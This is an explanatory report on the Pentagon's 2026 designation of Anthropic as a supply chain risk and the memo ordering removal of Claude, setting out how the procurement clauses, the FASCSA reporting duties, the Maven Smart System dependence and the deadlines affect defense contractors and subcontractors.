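# What the Pentagon's March 2026 order to remove Anthropic's AI means for defense contractors that build on Claude

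## How Claude came to be built into contractors' defense products

Claude is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarize documents, write computer code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks. Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, released the first version in March 2023. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, largely through software that other companies sell to them. On 6 March 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) ordered its commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Companies doing business with the Pentagon had the same 180 days to stop using those products on its contracts, CBS News reported in *Internal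 Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. How much work that meant for a company depended on where it used Claude in its business.

### The companies between Anthropic and the military

A prime contractor holds a contract directly with the government. A subcontractor supplies the prime contractor or another subcontractor, and its obligations come from its agreement with that company. An integrator combines other companies' software, including AI models, into a system for the customer, and may be a prime contractor or a subcontractor. The government acts through a contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign, change and end the contract. The law firm Goodwin Procter therefore advised companies in *Is Claude A Supply Chain Risk?* (2026) to ask their contracting officer or prime contractor about any restriction on Claude, and to keep to their existing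 terms until they received a written modification.

Obligations pass down this chain. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) approves cloud services for the Pentagon. Its guide to security requirements, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), describes a case in which one company runs its application in a second company's cloud, which sits in a third company's data center. All three must meet the security requirements. The prime contractor is responsible for the whole arrangement and must write them into every subcontract.

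A language model reaches a military user through the same kind of chain. Anthropic trains Claude and supplies a finished copy. A cloud provider, usually Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the documented cases, runs that copy on approved servers. An integrator connects it to the customer's data, writes the model's standing instructions (prompts), and builds the interface that analysts use.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely in Anthropic's favor in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and treated it as undisputed that the company only provides the model, either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model already in service. Each new version of Claude is a whole new model rather than an update to the old one, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test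 it before it goes into use. Removing Claude from a fielded product therefore fell to the companies that had built it in.

### From the first partnership to the 2025 agreement

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude was available inside Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), the part of its data-analysis software that connects language models to a customer's information. Palantir hosted the service, with AWS's support, in an environment approved for information up to SECRET. Few companies hold that approval. Axios, in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), noted that firms that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had a head start, and the deal let Anthropic benefit from Palantir's head start.

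From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, again through partners' platforms. When Anthropic announced the models that June, it said that they refuse less often when handling classified material, understand defense documents better, and do better with the languages and cybersecurity data that intelligence agencies care about. In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), a person familiar with the product said that the models could run in top secret environments. Claude Gov's monitoring layer is lighter than the commercial version's. It records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot block answers, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

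The district court dated the main approval for unclassified work to June 2025, when the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorized Claude at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5. AWS had already announced the approval on 23 May, in *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025). The notice covered only two Claude models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku.

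In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) announced awards with the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic described its award as a prototype "other transaction" agreement to build trial systems on Pentagon data. Such agreements are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the ban, calls this the company's first direct agreement with that office and describes the work as scoping possible uses, with a prototype to come later. When the agreement was awarded, Claude had already been running inside Palantir's software for eight months.

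### What the security approvals allow

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government-wide security review for cloud services. Its High baseline is stricter than its Moderate one. The Pentagon adds its own requirements and sorts information into Impact Levels by sensitivity. The table lists DISA's definitions alongside the routes to Claude described in the Palantir announcement, Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) and Albergotti's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (2026).

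| Level | Information it covers | Documented route to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Level 2 | Public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity | Google's Vertex AI; Amazon Bedrock |
| Impact Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but carries legal limits on handling | Amazon Bedrock |
| Impact Level 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | Amazon Bedrock |
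| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to SECRET | Palantir's AIP |
| Above SECRET | Outside the scale; the intelligence community offers its own approved clouds | Amazon's Top Secret cloud |

The Pentagon approves a commercial cloud service in two steps. DISA assesses the service and grants a provisional authorization, which means the service is secure enough to hold Pentagon information at a given level. The official responsible for each military system that uses the service then accepts the risk of that use and grants an authorization to operate.

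A provisional authorization covers one service, not the company that sells it. A company that builds an application on an approved cloud inherits some of the security work, but the application still needs its own authorization. The application may also lose that authorization if the underlying service loses its own. At Levels 4 and 5, DISA is mainly concerned with the systems and data that a contractor handles to fulfill a Pentagon contract, not the contractor's internal corporate cloud.

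### Four ways a contractor may depend on Claude

Dependence on Claude is most visible in delivered products that contain it. The integrator has chosen the model, written prompts for it and tested the combination, and military users rely on the output.

A contractor may instead rent Claude from a cloud provider. Amazon Bedrock lets customers use models from several developers through a standard software connection. Anthropic invited defense contractors and agencies to use Claude through Bedrock in GovCloud, the AWS regions for government work. AWS is the supplier in this arrangement, so a company that searched its vendor list for Anthropic could easily find nothing.

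Claude may also be part of software that the contractor buys, such as a document-search tool whose maker calls the model in the background, and the contractor may not know it is there. DISA requires cloud companies to disclose the other cloud services their products run on, but they do so when the Pentagon assesses them, which is of limited help to their business customers.

Finally, a contractor's staff may use Claude to draft documents or write code. AWS promoted the coding use for regulated work in a blog post now available as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Supercharge regulated workloads with Claude Code and Amazon Bedrock*. The post describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with a model in GovCloud for projects under export controls or at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The finished program runs without Claude, even if Claude wrote much of it. The district court acknowledged this looser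 connection when it described contractors' products that integrate Claude or "were created using Anthropic's technology to various degrees."

One company can depend on Claude in all of these ways at once. Goodwin Procter sorted the same uses by how they relate to government contracts: Claude as part of a deliverable, Claude used to perform a contract, and internal use unrelated to any contract. An office subscription can fall under either of the last two, depending on what the employee is working on.

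### Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System is by far the best-documented defense product that includes Claude. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employee protests. Palantir took its place soon afterwards and is now the prime integrator. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by researchers at CSIS, a Washington policy institute, who reviewed unpublished Palantir documents.

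Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence onto one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. A user can then compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Claude is separate from the image-recognition models and was added through AIP, where it powered tools for questioning documents, setting up assistants and building small functions without writing code. A source with direct knowledge of Claude's military work told CBS News that its main task was to find patterns in intelligence reports, summarize them and bring up relevant facts faster than an analyst could.

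Palantir's commercial customers choose from a catalog of models, but classified networks offered few options. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on those networks, and Claude had powered Maven's language functions up to the time CSIS wrote. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). By the time of that report, Palantir had moved Maven to other vendors' models.

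The reliance deepened as Maven grew. The original contract, signed in May 2024, was worth $480 million (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*). A year later the Pentagon added $795 million, bringing the total to nearly $1.3 billion through May 2029. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the Pentagon did so because it expected far more demand from military users. In September 2025 the U.S. Marine Corps announced a license giving every Marine access to Maven (*Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS later put the number at roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, so the figure deserves some caution.

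It is less clear how much of the software depended on Claude. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a customized application, and Palantir describes its software as able to work with many models. But Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said developers had built multiple prompts and workflows with "Claude code", and one of them expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of Maven. Both accounts can be right, since much of an application may depend on a model that forms only a small part of it. It is uncertain whether Reuters' sources meant the coding assistant or Claude in general. According to CSIS, neither the government nor its partners had publicly confirmed using Claude Code on Maven.

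There is little public evidence of Claude in defense products other than Palantir's. In July 2025 CDAO listed several other places where Pentagon staff could use commercial models, including the Advana data platform and an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage software, but it did not specify which of them offered Claude. Reuters named Lockheed Martin as a contractor likely to remove Anthropic's tools from its supply chain, but did not identify a Lockheed product that contained them.

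### The dispute over usage terms

Besides needing security approvals, military use of Claude was limited by Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's platform partners had agreed to a version for Pentagon work that was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language added to all Pentagon contracts for AI services. The Pentagon argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal, CBS News reported, and military officials told Albergotti that suppliers have no role in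 dictating how the military uses technology during operations. Planners also worried that they might rely on a company like Palantir and learn mid-operation that a supplier's terms prohibited what they were doing. Albergotti, citing several people briefed on the matter, traced the rupture to a conversation between Anthropic and Palantir after the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A Palantir executive took the conversation to mean that Anthropic disapproved of Claude's part in the raid and, according to a senior defense official, reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic called that account false.

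Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It defended the weapons restriction on grounds of reliability, saying in its complaint that it had neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal use without human oversight. It defended the surveillance restriction by arguing that AI allows analysis of Americans' information on a scale that Congress did not foresee when it wrote the existing laws. Anthropic also denied that the policy gave it any control over operations, and the district court agreed that the limits were purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. This addresses the fear of a remote shutdown better than the planners' worry about Palantir, because a contractor that had accepted the policy could still find that Anthropic's terms conflicted with the Pentagon's orders. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until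 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

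## The ban of February 2026 and the contract clauses that carry it

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" terms, President Donald Trump told every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using the company's technology immediately. Hegseth then wrote on X that he was having the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from certain procurements. His post went much further, saying that no contractor, supplier or partner doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic," effective immediately. He also gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

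Taken literally, the post would have stopped a shipbuilder from using Claude to answer questions from its cruise-line customers, and AWS from continuing to offer Claude to anyone. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, pointed out that neither Trump nor Hegseth had cited any legal authority. They thought the ban on commercial activity went beyond the law the Pentagon was most likely to invoke, but warned that the Pentagon could enforce the ban informally. They also could not rule out threats to designate other companies that kept doing business with Anthropic.

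The formal determination was narrower and applied only to Pentagon procurements. In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). One is 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), the Pentagon's own power to exclude a supplier from procurements for national security systems. The other is 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both letters covered Anthropic's affiliates and all of its products that met the legal definitions, not just Claude.

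The Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March. Amodei said the notice applied only to customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the rule and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because each law has its own route to judicial review.

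### Why the ban narrowed to defense work

Both laws let officials keep a supplier out of a government purchase, including as a subcontractor, but give them no power over a contractor's other business. Anthropic made this argument in its first public response, saying that a Section 3252 designation could not affect how contractors use Claude to serve other customers.

Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 bars federal contractors from using certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies, even in operations that have nothing to do with the government. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* compared Hegseth's post to that ban but noted that the ban had explicit statutory authorization, while no comparable procurement law clearly supported the post.

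The Department of Energy's *RFO Part 40 & 52 Model Text* (2026) reproduces a contract clause that contains both kinds of restriction. The clause's Section 889 paragraph applies "regardless of whether that use is in performance of work under a Federal contract," while its FASCSA paragraph covers only what a contractor provides or uses "as part of the performance of the contract."

Debarment, the usual way to shut a company out of federal contracting, would not have produced the result Hegseth wanted either. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explained that prime contractors generally may not award a debarred company a subcontract above $35,000 without government consent, but may still buy that company's off-the-shelf commercial products. The administration did not appear to have started debarment proceedings by 2 March, when the firm published its advice.

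### Section 3252 in a contract

Federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Pentagon adds its own rules in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Two DFARS texts put Section 3252 in front of contractors:

- DFARS 252.239-7017 appears in solicitations, the documents that invite bids. It notifies bidders that the Pentagon may use its Section 3252 powers and may consider public and non-public information about their supply chains, including intelligence.
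- DFARS 252.239-7018 appears in the contract as well. It requires the contractor to "mitigate supply chain risk in the provision of supplies and services to the Government."

Contracting officers must include both when they buy information technology that is a national security system, is part of one or supports one. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) currently defines a national security system as one that an agency, or someone acting for it, uses for intelligence, national security cryptology, or command and control of military forces. The definition also covers systems with equipment integral to a weapon, systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions, and systems that hold classified information. Routine business applications such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel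 management do not count as mission-critical.

Under Section 3252, senior officials can exclude a source from a competition if it fails a qualification standard or scores badly on a supply chain evaluation factor. They can also refuse to let a contractor subcontract with a particular source, or direct the contractor not to consider that source. The power over subcontracts matters most for Claude, which usually reaches the Pentagon through other companies.

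Before acting, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify congressional committees. An official who restricts disclosure of the reasons can also block a bid protest, the usual way for a company to challenge how an agency ran a competition. The question of whether Anthropic fits the statutory meaning of "supply chain risk" went to court.

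A contractor's duty before it receives an instruction is less clear. The mitigation clause contains no list of prohibited suppliers, no deadline and no reporting procedure. It also doesn't require contractors to pass the clause on to subcontractors (a "flow-down" requirement), so a prime contractor that wants the same promise from its suppliers must write it into their agreements. Mayer Brown warned that continuing to use Anthropic products on a contract with this clause might count as a failure to mitigate, even without a specific directive. Goodwin Procter, by contrast, advised waiting for a written modification.

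The two positions differ little in practice. A contracting officer could cite a general duty to mitigate risk against a company that knew of the designation and did nothing. It would be much harder to show a breach by a company that had identified its uses of Claude, asked for instructions and prepared a replacement.

The effect on agreements already in force is also somewhat uncertain. Mayer Brown read Section 3252 as letting officials act contract by contract, before a subcontract is awarded. The firm thought the Pentagon could in theory apply the statute to all its contracts if it followed the required process, and might read the statute as letting it order the termination of existing subcontracts. The law does not provide for waivers.

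### FASCSA and the duties in the FAR

FASCSA created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that recommends orders against risky suppliers. The council must assess the risk, consider less intrusive alternatives and notify the company before recommending an order. The Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security or the Director of National Intelligence can then issue the order for contracts under their authority. An exclusion order keeps a supplier or product out of procurements, and a removal order takes a product off government information systems. Before the Anthropic designation, the government had issued only one FASCSA order, against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis AG in September 2025, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW's Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

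An interim rule in the Federal Register (2023) brought these orders into contracts from solicitations issued on or after 4 December 2023. It also required contracting officers to add the main clause to existing indefinite-delivery contracts, under which agencies place orders over time. Many other contracts from before that date may not contain the clause.

The rule produced three FAR texts. FAR 52.204-28 is for contracts that many agencies buy through, such as the Federal Supply Schedules, when prohibition orders will apply to individual task or delivery orders. Under FAR 52.204-29, a company that submits a bid represents that it has made a reasonable inquiry and does not propose to provide or use anything that an applicable prohibition order covers, unless it discloses the item. The law firm Pillsbury describes these two texts in its guide to the rule.

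The main clause is *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023). Its duties apply during performance, in this order:

1. **Monitoring.** The contractor searches the System for Award Management (SAM.gov), the government's contractor database, for new FASCSA orders at least every three months, or as the contracting officer advises.
2. **Reasonable inquiry.** If a new order could affect its supply chain, the contractor checks whether it has provided the product to the government or used it on the contract. It must look at information already in its possession, but need not conduct an audit.
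3. **First report.** Within three business days of finding a prohibited product, or hearing of one from a subcontractor, the contractor reports it. The report identifies the contract, the product, its maker and any vendor in between, along with readily available information on mitigation. Reports on Pentagon contracts go through a dedicated website.
4. **Follow-up.** Within 10 business days of the first report, the contractor provides further information on mitigation and describes what it did to prevent the use and what it will do to prevent another.

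The contractor must also put the clause in every subcontract, including those for commercial products and services. It may leave out only the duty to search SAM.gov every quarter. A subcontractor that finds Claude in its software must therefore also report it.

The inquiry may be harder for a company that gets Claude through another vendor, because Anthropic may not appear in its payment records. Its technical records might still name Anthropic, and the clause covers any information the company holds about the identity of prohibited products.

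When the government adds a new order to a contract, a contractor that wants to keep using a product may ask for a waiver. The contractor must identify the product and explain why it uses the product. The contracting officer can decline to pursue the request. If the officer pursues it, the agency submits the request to the official who issued the order, under the revised rules in *FAR Overhaul*, with a compelling justification such as the effect on a critical mission. Mayer Brown cautioned that a FASCSA waiver might be of little use on Pentagon contracts, because a separate exclusion under Section 3252 would remain in place.

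### New clause numbers

The administration is rewriting the FAR, and agencies are using interim texts called class deviations while formal rulemaking continues. The Pentagon's deviation requires contracting officers to use the rewritten FAR part 40 instead of the codified version. It also moves the Section 3252 rules from DFARS subpart 239.73, which the letter to Anthropic cited, to DFARS 240.271. The two DFARS texts keep their numbers. On 23 June 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed permanent FAR rules that are numbered differently again.

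| Purpose | Codified number | Number under the deviation | Number proposed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of Section 3252 powers | DFARS 252.239-7017 | Unchanged | Not part of the FAR proposal |
| Duty to mitigate supply chain risk | DFARS 252.239-7018 | Unchanged | Not part of the FAR proposal |
| Bidder's representation on FASCSA orders | FAR 52.204-29 | FAR 52.240-90 | FAR 52.240-2 |
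| FASCSA prohibition, inquiry and reporting | FAR 52.204-30 | FAR 52.240-91 | FAR 52.240-3 |

The rewritten FAR part 40 has no separate counterpart to 52.204-28. Instead, the agency that awards a shared contract uses an alternate version of 52.240-91 to apply the orders to the basic contract.

FAR 52.240-91 also changes the reporting deadline. It requires a report within 72 hours, and another within 72 hours if the contractor later discovers required information that was missing. A contractor that finds Claude on a Friday afternoon would have until Wednesday to make its first report under the older clause, but only until Monday afternoon under the newer one. Companies with several Pentagon contracts may be under both clauses, so they need to check each contract.

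### Is the Anthropic determination a "FASCSA order"?

The reporting duties in FAR 52.204-30 apply only if there is a "FASCSA order." Lawyers disagree about whether the Pentagon's determination under Section 4713 is one.

Mayer Brown and Kilpatrick both treated the designation as a FASCSA order. In March, Mayer Brown advised that contractors with FAR 52.204-30 in their contracts had to make a reasonable inquiry and report any use of Anthropic products within three business days, even if nobody had modified their contracts. Kilpatrick told companies to check their contracts for the clause.

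JD Supra's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* took the opposite view, finding no FAR clause attached to the designation and no requirement to make a representation in SAM.gov. A second JD Supra article, *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban*, explained that the council normally recommends a FASCSA order and the government then publishes it on SAM.gov.

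The text of FAR 52.204-30 favors the narrower reading, that the clause covers only orders that come through the Federal Acquisition Security Council. It defines a FASCSA order by reference to 41 CFR 201-1.303(d) and (e). Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) distinguishes the council's orders, which the existing FAR clauses implement, from "covered procurement actions" under Section 4713, in which a single agency acts against a supply chain risk in its own purchases. The proposed rules would add representations and performance requirements for covered procurement actions, and Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026) also describes that framework as new. There would be little need for it if FAR 52.204-30 already covered those actions. Mayer Brown's March advice also mentions no council recommendation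 against Anthropic.

Even if the determination were a FASCSA order, it would not automatically prohibit Claude on existing contracts. Under paragraph (b)(4) of the clause, an order issued after the solicitation applies to a contract only if the government adds it by amendment or modification. The same paragraph refers to the inquiry and reporting duties, which apply to new orders as well. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, the Acronis order worked the same way. The prohibition covered new awards, but existing contractors with the clause still had to investigate and report.

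The disagreement is therefore mainly about reporting. Mayer Brown reads FAR 52.204-30 as requiring a contractor that found Claude in use to report it within three business days, but not yet to stop using it. On the narrower reading, the clause required nothing until the government issued a qualifying order. The Pentagon could still restrict Claude through a new solicitation, a contract modification or a direction under Section 3252.

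### One company, three uses of Claude

Suppose a company uses Claude in software it supplies under a missile-defense contract, in its payroll office, and in a scheduling product it sells to private hospitals. The missile-defense contract contains both DFARS 252.239-7018 and FAR 52.204-30.

| Use of Claude | Hegseth's post | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defense software | Barred | Covered | Covered, if the determination is a FASCSA order; prohibited after a contract modification |
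| Payroll office | Barred | Very probably not covered | Probably not covered, unless payroll forms part of contract performance |
| Private hospital product | Barred | Not covered | Not covered |

The missile-defense software is the clearest case because it forms part of a weapon system or of the command and control around it, so the Pentagon can direct the company to exclude Anthropic under Section 3252. Claude might fall under the rules even if the company's engineers used it only to build the software. The DFARS definition of information technology excludes equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally, but includes tools that it uses to a significant extent in performing the contract. The rules do not specify how much use is significant.

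The hospital scheduling tool falls outside both laws as long as its customers are private. If a military hospital bought it, FASCSA could apply because the Pentagon would be the customer, even though the tool is unlikely to be part of a national security system. The letters to Anthropic covered only Pentagon procurements, so they would not cover a sale to a hospital run by Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency.

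A contractor's payroll system is a harder case. Section 3252 is a poor fit because the company runs the system for itself, not on behalf of an agency, and the definition of a national security system treats payroll as routine administration. FASCSA covers a broader range of technology, including services with "embedded or incidental information technology." Its coverage of payroll depends on whether the company uses the system "as part of the performance of the contract," and FAR 52.204-30 does not define performance.

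Paying employees would naturally count as part of running the company, since it would have a payroll with or without the missile contract. The National Law Review also stresses that "use" in the FASCSA clauses means use in performing the covered contract, which is narrower than the use that Section 889 prohibits. But if the same system sorts engineers' hours by project and produces the labor charges that the company bills to the Pentagon, a contracting officer could reasonably argue that this part of the system supports performance of the contract.

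Shared engineering tools raise the same problem more often. A programmer may use one Claude subscription for both missile software and the hospital product. A document assistant may search both projects' files, including controlled unclassified information, whose processing FASCSA specifically covers. Mayer Brown told contractors to inventory such shared functions separately from direct contract work and purely commercial use, but did not say whether the clauses apply to those functions.

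A company can keep using Claude commercially if it can separate that use from its defense work, for example with different accounts, access controls and records of which staff used Claude for which project. If it can't, removing Claude from the whole business may be easier. That would be much of what Hegseth's post demanded, although neither law requires it.

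## What the 6 March memo requires of contractors

The Pentagon sent its own leaders instructions for carrying out the ban in a memo titled "Removal of Anthropic, PBC Products in DoW Systems," separate from the designation letters it addressed to Anthropic. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, signed the memo. Officials distributed it on 9 March, and CBS News later obtained a copy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the memo 5 March, but press reports date it 6 March, the day from which contractors' deadlines count.

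General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) lists the memo's addressees as senior Pentagon leadership, the commanders of the combatant commands, and the directors of defense agencies and field activities. The list includes no contractors. Davies was giving orders to "components," the Pentagon's word for its military services, commands and agencies, so most of the memo's requirements for companies depend on someone else passing them on.

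### The provisions

The memo gave Pentagon components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks." Components also had to remove the products from various lists and markets through which the Pentagon buys technology. The order covering systems and networks is broader than Section 3252, which applies only to national security systems, so Claude must be removed from an Army payroll application as well as from a targeting system.

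Davies told officials to give priority to systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, as Alper reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). CBS News also listed cyber warfare among the key systems. Davies's stated reason was that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter." The same 180-day limit applied to every system, so the priority list affected only the order of the work. A contractor on a missile-defense program could expect to hear from its customer earlier than one that runs a personnel database.

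The memo's main provision for companies bans them from using Anthropic products in work related to Pentagon contracts once the 180 days are over. The ban covers all contracts with the "defense industrial base," the companies that supply the military. The memo also directs leaders to put the restriction into "all current and future contracts." Four technology trade associations quoted that phrase in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which they filed in support of Anthropic in one of its lawsuits.

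The memo's requirement is much narrower than Hegseth's post of 27 February because it doesn't cover a company's work for private customers. But it is broader than the contract clauses behind the ban, which appear in only some Pentagon contracts and mostly concern information technology. Read literally, "all" contracts would include one for office furniture if the manufacturer used Claude to prepare the drawings.

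### The contractor's deadlines

The memo sets two dates for contractors:

- **5 April 2026 (day 30).** Contracting officers must have notified their contractors of the requirement.
- **2 September 2026 (day 180).** Contractors must have stopped using Anthropic products on Pentagon work and certified full compliance, in writing, to their contracting officer.

The Hill's *Military commanders given deadline to remove Anthropic products from systems* (2026) also gives 2 September as the contractors' deadline. The April memo restarted the 180-day period, which moved the deadline to 29 September.

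The 180 days ran from the date of the memo, so any delay inside the Pentagon in notifying contractors left them less time for the technical work. A contractor notified on 5 April had 150 days left until the original deadline, and one notified on 9 July had 55.

Some companies also had less time because contracting officers could demand representations under individual contracts before the 180 days ended. TechNet and the other associations reported in April that the Pentagon was already pressing their members to start complying within days or weeks. They also objected that contractors had the harder job, since a contractor had to find every point of contact between Claude and its Pentagon work, design a replacement, and certify the result contract by contract. The associations were arguing for Anthropic and had reason to stress the burden, but the steps they describe follow from the memo's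 terms.

"Full compliance" is also a demanding standard. Suppose a company supplies ten products under one contract and has removed Claude from nine, but is still testing a replacement in the tenth. It cannot truthfully certify full compliance. Its options are to withdraw the tenth product, get the customer to accept a qualified statement, or find a Pentagon component willing to seek an exemption.

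### From the memo to a subcontractor

The Air Force is the best-documented example of a service passing the order down. It issued its own order to implement the March memo on 21 May, eleven weeks after the memo, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force order was less than a page long and referred to the chief information officer's directive. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which runs much of the service's research contracting, then wrote to its contractors on 9 July to "formally notify" them, more than three months after the March memo's date for notices. The letter implies that some contractors had already heard from the laboratory's contracting staff.

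Other companies learned of the requirement from the contractors they supply. In April, General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, sent its suppliers a summary of the memo. It told them to review the memo and their orders from General Atomics, and warned that it might ask them to confirm compliance. A small manufacturer that supplied General Atomics and also held an AFRL contract could have heard from General Atomics three months before it heard from the government.

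| Who | What they must do | What binds them |
|---|---|---|
| Military component | Remove Anthropic products from its own systems; pass the order to its contracting offices | The March memo |
| Contracting officer | Notify contractors; put the restriction into contracts | The March memo |
| Prime contractor | End the use of Anthropic products on the contract; question its suppliers; certify to the contracting officer | Its contract, including any modification |
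| Subcontractor | Check its own tools and suppliers; answer the company above it | Its agreement with that company |

The last row shows a gap in the memo, which requires members of the defense industrial base to certify to "their" contracting officer. A subcontractor has no contracting officer for its subcontracted work, so it gives its statement to the prime contractor, which has to rely on that statement when making its own.

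In a hypothetical missile-defense program, the prime contractor buys an analysis system from an integrator. The system includes a small software company's document-search tool, which calls Claude through a cloud provider. The component instructs the contracting officer, who notifies the prime contractor, who asks the integrator, who asks the software company. The software company may be the only one that knows the tool uses Claude. If it answers wrongly, or nobody asks it, the prime contractor signs a false certification in good faith.

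An early response came from the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors. Its spokesperson said in Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026) that both prime contractors and subcontractors would have to assess their reliance on Anthropic, "scrub supply chains," attest to compliance and coordinate with contracting officers.

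### What a contracting officer's notice adds

Davies can direct the Pentagon's components, but she cannot change a company's contract by writing to them, because a contractor's obligations come from the agreement it signed and the laws and clauses that apply to it. In the memo, she tells leaders to put the restriction into each contract, which would be unnecessary if the memo itself bound contractors.

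The effect of a notice depends on what it contains. A notice that only informs the contractor of the restriction adds no new term to the contract, although the company can no longer claim it did not know about the restriction. If the notice asks for information or a signed certification, the contractor needs to know what obliges it to answer. The contracting officer may instead issue a modification, which changes the contract itself.

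AFRL evidently regarded its July letter as a notice rather than a contract modification, because it wrote that its schedule would leave time for "any necessary modifications to your contract."

General Atomics' notice was more explicit, ending with a disclaimer that nothing in it directs or authorizes deviation from the terms of any order. If an order specifies a tool that runs on Claude, the supplier has been told to comply with the ban but has no permission to deliver something different. It would need General Atomics to change the order before it could safely switch tools.

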